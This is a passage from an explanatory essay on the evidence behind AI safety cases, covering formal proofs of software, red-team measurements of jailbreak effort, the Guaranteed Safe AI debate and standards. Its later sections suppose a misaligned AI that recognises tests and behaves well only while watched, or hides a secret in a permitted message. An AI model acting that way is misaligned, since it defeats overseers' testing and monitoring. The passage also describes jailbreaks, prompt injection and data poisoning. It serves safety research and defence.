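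In all these designs the adversary controls text that the assistant reads. Costa and colleagues assume that the language models, the tool descriptions and the user are trustworthy, so their threat model excludes a supplier who plants a backdoor in the planning model. They also need the rest of the computer to work correctly. An attacker who exploits a bug in the library that opens an attachment might take over the machine and skip the policy checks.

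### ARIA and RAND turn to infrastructure

A British programme that began with a more ambitious plan for AI itself later made the security of this ordinary software a priority. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, published the original thesis of its Safeguarded AI programme in early 2024. ARIA hoped to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the current programme director, Ammann, recalls that ARIA also wanted to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verifiable "gatekeeper". This idea is close to the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, which her predecessor, David Dalrymple, co-wrote.

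In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a dedicated team to train specialised AI models to use the programme's mathematical tools. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than expected, and he now thought that general-purpose models would soon acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. He had already concluded that the selection process would more likely than not end without a winner.

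The £18 million set aside for machine learning went to the tools instead. ARIA had planned the tools mainly for systems that control physical equipment, but widened their scope to include verifying software and hardware and auditing groups of AI agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now use the internet for connections that once had their own wires.

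Ammann says the programme also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. It now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. A gatekeeper was meant to restrain a powerful AI system, whereas a verified firewall protects a network against any attacker, human or AI. The firewall could be useful even if no AI company adopted a gatekeeper, but it would not stop a company from deploying an unsafe model.

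ARIA had a precedent for thinking that verified software could withstand real attackers. In HACMS, a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA, red teams attacked systems that contained formally verified components, including a helicopter that could carry a crew. One component was seL4, a microkernel (the small central part of an operating system). Ammann reports that the verified components withstood the attacks. In 1983, the Orange Book required a similar combination of proof and attack for its top class.

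In June 2026, the research institute RAND surveyed experts to determine whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the computers that run AI models, according to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026). Two months later, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed a design for data centres that could protect trained models from the most advanced state attackers. The design divides the data centre into separate zones, uses hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, and relies on formally verified protocols for communication between zones. A spy would have to get past these barriers to steal a model's weights, and designers can specify the barriers without knowing anything about how the model works.

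### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Dalrymple's prediction about general-purpose models proved right within a year. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Researchers from both computer security and formal methods wrote it. They include Nicholas Carlini, who helped to break defensive distillation, and Dino Distefano and Jason Gross, who are known for their work on program verification.

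The project started from fuzz tests that already existed. A fuzz test is a short program that passes generated input to a library and watches for a crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such tests continuously on many widely used libraries. Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these tests into statements of the following form:

**for every input smaller than 64 MB, the test program ends normally**

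"Ends normally" means that the program finishes without crashing, making a memory-safety error or failing an assertion, a check that the programmer wrote into the code. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a system similar to Lean, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

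OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. While trying to write them, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Where Claude had to change the code first, the proof covers the repaired version, so users of the original are not protected until they install it.

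The guarantee also applies only to programs that do one thing at a time and were compiled for RISC-V, a processor design much less common than those in most laptops and phones. It assumes a fixed amount of memory and a particular model of how Linux behaves, and it covers only the parts of each library that the fuzz tests reach. EconoTimes notes that the libraries may still contain other bugs.

A library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. For one program, the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software, Claude proved the stronger claim that the code follows the published standard for its data format. The earlier proof for seL4 was stronger in the same way, showing that about 8,700 lines of code did exactly what their specification required for every input, but it took experts years. The 123 libraries are therefore better evidence that simple guarantees have become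 easy to prove than that complete ones have.

Still, freedom from crashes and memory errors is valuable in security, because attackers often use memory errors to take over a machine. This property is also easy to specify, unlike what makes an image look like a 7, and the same one-sentence specification covers all 123 libraries.

Two other projects soon extended such proofs to more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers everything a complete Linux program does on an x86 processor, the type in most servers. In November, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used machine code for Arm processors in *AlphaProof Code* to prove security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal, including that stealing a user's current keys does not expose earlier messages. These proofs start from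 the unmodified code, which narrows the gap between model and implementation that Herley and van Oorschot had illustrated with SSH.

### What people still have to check

A proof assistant's kernel can check that a theorem follows from its definitions, but it cannot check whether the definitions describe the real program or whether the theorem is the one people need. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, applied this objection to the 123 libraries. A bug report is as easy to check as a counterexample, but an error in any of a proof's definitions can invalidate the proof, and such errors are hard to see. The trusted computing base includes the models of the processor and of Linux, and Keles considers it still huge.

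Keles also argues that the old way of establishing trust no longer works. People trusted seL4 because experts had staked their reputations on it and others had reviewed and built on it for years, and even so it turned out to have bugs. AI can now produce verified software much faster than anyone can review it that way. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties proved and the assumptions made.

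Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give evidence that AI systems make mistakes that a kernel cannot catch. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, so they have a commercial interest in the need for expert help, but their examples are concrete. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Claude essentially reproduced the model printed in the original paper on Etcd's method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In a benchmark that included this task, AI systems from leading companies scored nearly 100% on correct syntax but about 46% on agreement with the real program.

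A specification can fail just as quietly. In another example, a researcher gave an AI system a deliberately wrong piece of arithmetic to translate into Lean:

**if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51**

The correct value is 45. The system translated the statement but added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem applies to no value of x, and Lean will accept a proof of it. A reviewer could catch this by trying to find a value of x that meets both conditions. An impossible condition is much harder to notice in a specification for a large program. Tolmach and Klaus also cite a study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in specifications that AI had written.

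The 123-library project avoids much of this problem. Its specifications came from fuzz tests that people had already written, so Claude did not have to guess what the programmers wanted. The proofs are also about the compiled code, not an AI system's description of it, so the compiler is not part of the trusted computing base and there is no need to model the programming language. Keles accepts both advantages but thinks they solve only a small part of the problem.

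His estimate of what remains may be too pessimistic. Chaudhuri and colleagues' proofs about Signal run to 6.5 million lines, but they depend on only about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions. A team can review 26,000 lines, particularly because the part that describes the processor is the same for every program and needs only one careful review. Anthropic has published trusted components from its own project and invited others to check them. To test a model of the machine with little effort, Tolmach and Klaus suggest a form of fuzzing that runs the model and the real system on the same generated inputs and compares the results.

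The specifications need a different kind of review. Ammann expects trust to depend more on them as proofs become easier to produce, and ARIA is funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unexpected cases. Keles doubts this can work for every part of a system. He argues that a database has a precise job, but that correctness is harder to define for software closer to its users. An assistant that handles email contains both kinds of software. The company can state exactly who may read the Project X budget and prove that the interpreter enforces that rule, but it has no formula that defines whether the assistant understood which budget the user meant.

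## What each kind of evidence supports in a safety case for advanced AI

A company that wants to deploy an email assistant may have a proof about the interpreter, red-team results for the language model, and only its own judgement about whether users will notice a false summary. The company has to combine all three to decide whether the assistant is safe enough. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries do this by writing a safety case.

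### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is an established fact, such as a test result or a proof, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers usually split a large claim into smaller ones until they have evidence for each. For the email assistant, part of the case might be:

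- **Claim:** the assistant never sends a confidential file to an outsider.
- **Argument:** only the interpreter can send files, it sends them only to people on the file's access list, and the list contains no outsiders.
- **Evidence:** an inspection of the computer's permissions, a proof about the interpreter, and an audit of the list.

Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that would break the argument. One defeater here is that a contractor on the list may have left last month. People who write good safety cases look for such doubts and answer them in writing.

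*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal start of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers have mostly used them for accidents and have kept security cases separate. An attacker changes which premises of a safety case matter. Suppose one access list in a thousand still includes a former contractor. This hardly affects the risk of files going astray by accident, but a thief would look for that contractor's old email account and break into it.

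A safety case is adversarially robust if its argument still holds when someone searches for its weakest premise.

### A case built on red-team effort

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, imagine a developer whose assistant could help a novice cause harm on a large scale. A novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer wants to show that the assistant does not raise expected harm above a set threshold, and splits this into three claims:

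1. The only way the assistant could add that much risk is by helping novices along one known pathway, such as developing a pathogen.
2. The safeguards, together with the developer's response to new attacks, keep that risk below the threshold.
3. The safeguards stay in place.

The safeguards are refusal training, classifiers on prompts and answers, identity checks, account bans, a bounty for jailbreaks, and daily updates that patch known jailbreaks.

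To test safeguards, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the pathway to harm. Members of a red team then try to get answers, in any order and with any wording. Each answer gets a score from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). For each member, the developer plots how many requests that person has gotten the model to fulfill over time. Unlike an attack success rate, this curve measures how long attacks take.

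The developer adjusts the curves for safeguards that are awkward to test directly. Banning testers would waste their time, so the system flags when it would have banned them and adds hours to their total. A second team finds out how many hours to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts adjust that number for illegal methods the team cannot use. If a tester spends ten hours finding a jailbreak and would have lost two accounts that take five hours each to replace, the curve records 20 hours.

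Patching needs a different correction, because a tester who found a universal jailbreak could get every answer in an afternoon, before the daily update. Clymer and colleagues assume that a real novice could use only about three answers a day, since the rest of the work takes time. The test system therefore updates after every three fulfilled requests or after 24 hours, whichever comes first.

### From effort to expected harm

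Knowing that a jailbreak takes 20 hours doesn't tell anyone how much harm the safeguards prevent. Clymer and colleagues estimate this with what they call an uplift model:

**expected yearly harm = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The developer calculates the harm with the guarded assistant and with no assistant. The difference is the uplift, the harm the assistant adds.

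The red-team results enter through p(t). If a novice makes Q requests per day, and evading the safeguards for r requests takes time E(r), then:

**p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)**

A novice with the guarded assistant gets as far as one with the unguarded assistant, but needs the extra time E(r) to do it.

Suppose there are ten attempts a year. Five are by people who give up after 30 days and five by people who give up after 90. Evading the safeguards takes twice as long as the rest of the work, so 90 days with the guarded assistant achieve as much as 30 days with the unguarded one. With invented success rates, the results might be:

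| | Success within 30 days | Success within 90 days | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 1% | 0.055 |
| Unguarded assistant | 2% | 10% | 0.6 |
| Guarded assistant | 0.2% | 2% | 0.11 |

The unguarded assistant adds 0.545 successes a year and the guarded one adds 0.055, so the safeguards remove about 90% of the added risk. Multiplying either rate by D gives the expected harm.

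If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, E(r) falls almost to zero for everyone, and the yearly figure moves from 0.11 towards 0.6. When Clymer and colleagues simulated this, risk rose gradually because novices still needed time to finish their work, and it took three months to cross the threshold. They therefore allow the developer one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access, and require red-teaming to continue as long as the assistant is in use.

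They call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Nobody has good data on how many people would attempt such an attack or how long they would persist, so the developer has to ask experts. The model is still useful because the developer has to write down these guesses to use it, and critics can then dispute them one at a time.

### Where an attacker would press

The case depends on the red team being at least as capable as the people it represents. Clymer and colleagues support this premise by hiring testers with a record of evading safeguards, paying them well for success, and excluding anyone who owns shares in the developer. The testers may also use any jailbreak they can find online or buy. These measures make the premise convincing for a lone novice but not for a well-funded group, which the case has to rule out separately in its first claim.

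The premise that the safeguards stay in place is also open to attack. Clymer and colleagues support it partly by judging that no outsider is likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. A government that stole the model's weights could run the model without any safeguards, so a case for a very capable model would need evidence about the security of its data centres.

They dismiss data poisoning because, they argue, nobody who might poison a model would plausibly want to help novices make pathogens. Later results from Souly and colleagues suggest that poisoning takes few resources, so the dismissal depends entirely on this assumption about motive.

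Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method works badly if an attacker needs only a few answers or can cause the harm within days. The developer's month to respond would then be too long. For many of the other premises, the only evidence they list is expert assessment.

Google DeepMind's plan for testing safeguards starts from a similar concern. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls it naive to argue that outsiders cannot misuse a model if the developer's own testers cannot, since outsiders may put in far more effort. Under the plan, the developer therefore writes a detailed argument that the safeguards are sufficient, identifies its key assumptions, and has a red team attack them in what the paper calls a stress test.

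To make up for the testers' limited time, the developer gives them advantages, such as classifiers set to a more lenient threshold or full knowledge of the safeguards. Shah and colleagues also want the testers to be separate from the people who built the safeguards, since a single team might overlook the same weakness in both building and testing. A lenient threshold can stand in for an attacker who tries more often, but it is less useful for simulating one who knows a technique the testers have never thought of.

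They distinguish a red-teamed safety case from an inability case, in which tests show that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm even without safeguards. Red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but they say that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. The uplift model is one attempt to relate the two.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a safety case in the verification style. The co-authors include Christian Szegedy, who helped to discover adversarial examples, Clark Barrett, who helped to develop Reluplex, and Sanjit Seshia. Their proposal has three components:

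- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. It has to represent both known probabilities and uncertainties to which nobody can assign a probability.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The result is a guarantee of the form:

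**in every situation the world model allows, the system's effects meet the specification**

The ACAS Xu proofs covered only a network's advice, while a proof of this kind would also cover what happens to the aircraft. Dalrymple and colleagues want such guarantees because AI systems will face adversaries, and an attacker may always be better at finding dangerous inputs than the testers were. One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification would require the risk of harmful uses to stay below a set limit, and the machine would make only sequences that come with a proof that they meet it.

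### The dispute over the world model

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of the proposal's co-authors, names an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantive critiques.

Dickson's main objection is that people can prove things about symbols but not about the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal methods to show that the design of a landing computer was free of certain errors, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

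He thinks the most serious AI threats are too complicated to model. To know whether a new virus would harm people, one might have to simulate its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a valid proof about a DNA machine, a buyer would again face the problem of the untrusted supplier, because they could not easily tell whether their machine was the one in the proof.

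Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks the framework moves the problem elsewhere, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

Supporters reply that a useful specification can be much narrower. For example, proving that a DNA synthesis machine cannot make any pathogen on a list requires no model of the human body. This answers the objection about complexity but weakens the safety claim, because a terrorist could order a dangerous sequence that is missing from the list, or order harmless fragments and join them later.

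Steve Omohundro, another co-author, replied to Dickson that physicists already know the laws behind everyday events and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models. He wants makers of self-driving cars to model every level of the system and publish safety certificates that a computer can check. More persuasively, he argues that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify, so nobody has to verify arbitrary ones. Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries support his optimism about software. They offer less support for his argument about physics, because knowing the laws that govern atoms does not provide a usable model of an infection.

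A third reply is that a world model can be useful without being exact, provided it includes everything that could happen. A braking system's designer only needs to prove that the car stops in time at every level of grip from ice to dry road, and doesn't need to know the grip on a particular day. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could build such a model of human psychology. For a chatbot that might manipulate people, a model that included every possible reaction would probably be too broad to support any useful proof.

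Supporters also suggest monitoring the world while the system runs and switching to a safe mode if the model's assumptions fail. The proof establishes that the system is safe if the assumptions hold, and the monitor checks whether they do. Monitoring is therefore useful even if the guarantee is real, contrary to an objection by another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. But the monitor becomes part of the trusted computing base, so an attacker who can feed it false readings can defeat the whole safety argument.

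In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark (2025) proposes a way around the problem but does not answer Dickson. A developer would have a powerful network write an ordinary program and prove that the program meets its specification, then deploy the program instead of the network. In his team's tests, AI systems managed this for 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and 27% in Lean. Those figures are a year old, and AI systems have since become much better at such proofs. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to turn a larger share of what they know into programs, which could make them easier to control. His method suits a messaging app or an interpreter, but the developer would still lack a specification for reading handwritten digits or understanding an email.

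### Three hundred failed attempts and a proof

Suppose that a red team makes 300 independent attempts to get the Project X budget out of the email assistant, and all of them fail. If each attempt had a probability p of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result is the one for which this chance is 5%:

**(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/300 = 1%**

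The company can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%, but only for attempts like the ones it sampled. An attacker has several ways to escape that condition:

- **Use a different kind of attack.** GPT-5 Mini always resisted the standard prompt injection but often fell to Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search. No number of failures with the first would have predicted the second.
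- **Exploit repetition in the tests.** If ten testers had one idea each and tried it 30 times, the company may really have only ten independent attempts. The upper bound is then about 26%.
- **Try more often.** At a success rate of 1%, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once. To be 95% confident that 1,000 attempts would all fail with a probability of at least 95%, the company would need about 58,000 failed tests.

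Now suppose the company also has a proof that the interpreter sends a file only to people on its access list. For every possible email, the chance that the interpreter breaks this rule is zero, regardless of the attacker's skill or number of attempts. But the proof covers only this rule. An attacker might still get onto the access list, exploit a bug in the program that opens attachments, or use a false summary to persuade the user to send the file by hand. The theorem would still be true after any of these attacks, but a different premise of the safety case would be false.

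One argument can use both kinds of evidence. Because the proof already covers the interpreter's decisions, the red team can spend all 300 attempts on the routes that remain and on the assumptions behind the proof. For a single attack:

**chance of success ≤ chance that a premise of the proof is false + chance of success by a route outside the proof**

If the company puts the first chance at 2%, and the failed attempts limit the second to 1%, the total is at most 3%. This is only a rough guide, because the 2% is a judgement and the 1% is a statistical bound. Over 1,000 attempts, the 1% could grow to near certainty, but the 2% would not grow, because a true premise stays true however often someone attacks, as long as the system stays the same. The company should therefore cover as many actions as it can with the proof, and limit how often anyone can try the rest.

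### When the AI system is the adversary

Shah and colleagues plan for a misaligned AI system as well as human adversaries. Such a system knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend. They would first try to train the system to have acceptable goals. In case that fails, they would also limit its access and monitor what it does, as a company would with an employee it cannot trust. They took this second line of defence largely from computer security.

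A misaligned system could undermine the premise that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, which an outsider could not easily do. Clymer and colleagues also rely on this premise, and they support it by arguing that a model is unlikely to have goals that would lead it to help novices make weapons, and that models did not appear able to deceive testers reliably. The first reason applies only to this kind of misuse, and the second was a judgement about the models of 2025. If a model could recognise a test and behave well during it, all 300 attempts might fail without revealing how the model would behave afterwards.

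A proof about every input covers the inputs the system will receive in use as well as those in the test. Dalrymple and colleagues give this as one reason for wanting guarantees. However, a capable system could search for harmful actions that the world model leaves out. If the specification restricts only which files the system sends, it could hide a secret in the wording of a permitted message.

Shah and colleagues considered approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees but doubted that these would be ready in time, since they thought it plausible that very powerful AI would exist by 2030. They chose methods that developers can quickly add to current systems, and did not try to protect against arbitrarily capable AI. Their disagreement with Dalrymple and colleagues is therefore partly about timing. Proofs about the surrounding software offer some common ground. A rule about who may receive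 a file holds whether the attempt to break it comes from an attacker's email or from the model itself, as long as the model can act only through the interpreter.

### What standards bodies accept

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) have published guidance that fits different parts of a safety case. NIST's AI 100-2, updated in 2025, classifies attacks on AI systems, including evasion, poisoning, prompt injection and misuse. A developer can use it to check that a threat model covers the known kinds of attack. ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, which helps a developer state and prove properties such as local robustness.

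Neither document specifies how much evidence makes a system safe enough to deploy. A bank could follow the ISO standard carefully, prove that its digit classifier is robust to changes of 0.1, and still ignore poisoned training data, an attack in NIST's taxonomy. It could also consider every attack in the taxonomy and have only weak evidence that the classifier resists each one.

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Its announcement concluded that there will always be some prompt that makes an AI system disregard its rules. The proof is by NIST's own Apostol Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, who adapted a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It concerns statements of this kind about a forbidden prompt x:

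**every program that outputs x is longer than n**

Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and Vassilev argues that there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so there is some forbidden prompt x that no program that short outputs. For large n, a checker can't prove this about any x. If it could, a simple program could search through all possible proofs until it found such a proof, then output the x it was about. The program has to contain the number n, but writing n down takes few digits, so for large n the whole program is shorter than n. It would output x, contradicting what the checker proved.

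This shows that some truths about program length are unprovable, but not that a harmful prompt will get past every guardrail. Blocking a prompt does not require knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For example, a guardrail that rejects every prompt would be useless, but no harmful prompt would get past it.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a more relevant result because it accounts for usefulness. It covers guardrails that decide whether an agent may run a program, where the danger depends on what the program does. No such guardrail can block every dangerous program while allowing every harmless one. A finite blacklist will always miss some dangerous programs because there are infinitely many.

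Despite its title, the paper does not rule out a guardrail that blocks every dangerous program and some harmless ones. Sound but incomplete verifiers involve the same compromise. An agent's developer could likewise run only programs that come with a proof of safety, as Omohundro suggests, and accept that the agent will be less useful.

Vassilev's advice is sensible even though his theorem does not establish the need for it. He recommends constant red-teaming, regular updates to the guardrails, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have. This fits Clymer and colleagues' safety case, which depends on how much effort it takes to evade safeguards and requires the developer to keep measuring that effort. Under either approach, red-team results from a year ago are weak evidence about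 current risk.

### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, safety assurance researchers at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the practice behind it. AI safety cases usually defend the release of a finished model on the grounds that tests found no serious problem. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. For an AI model, such decisions would include removing dangerous material from the training data.

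Clymer and colleagues' safety case addresses part of this criticism because testing continues after release. But its safeguards mostly control access to a dangerous ability that the model already has. A model that never acquired the ability would remain safer even if someone stole its weights.

Clymer and colleagues compare expected harm with a fixed threshold, whereas British safety engineers generally have to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning until the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit. Under the British rule, a developer whose system's expected harm was already below the threshold would still have to adopt a cheap safeguard that reduced the risk further.

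Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a company writes a safety case to justify a decision it has already made. They relate this to a criticism by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to overlook defeaters. Security researchers faced a similar problem when the inventors of defences tested their own work, so they had other people design the attacks. A developer could likewise pay outsiders to find the weakest premise in its safety case.

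Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal methods will work for large general-purpose networks, since people have long questioned whether these methods are practical even for ordinary software. The recent proofs about software libraries have weakened this argument from ordinary software, but language models remain far beyond what verifiers can handle.

Lee and colleagues count formal methods as one of seven kinds of evidence. They also give several reasons why traditional safety cases fit AI badly. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. There is often no agreed right answer to test against, so evaluators may have to compare the model with existing human or automated systems. A company that builds on another firm's model may also find that the supplier has changed it without notice. The company's 300 failed attempts and any robustness proof about the old weights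 would then apply to a model it no longer uses. The proof about the interpreter would still hold, because it doesn't depend on the model.
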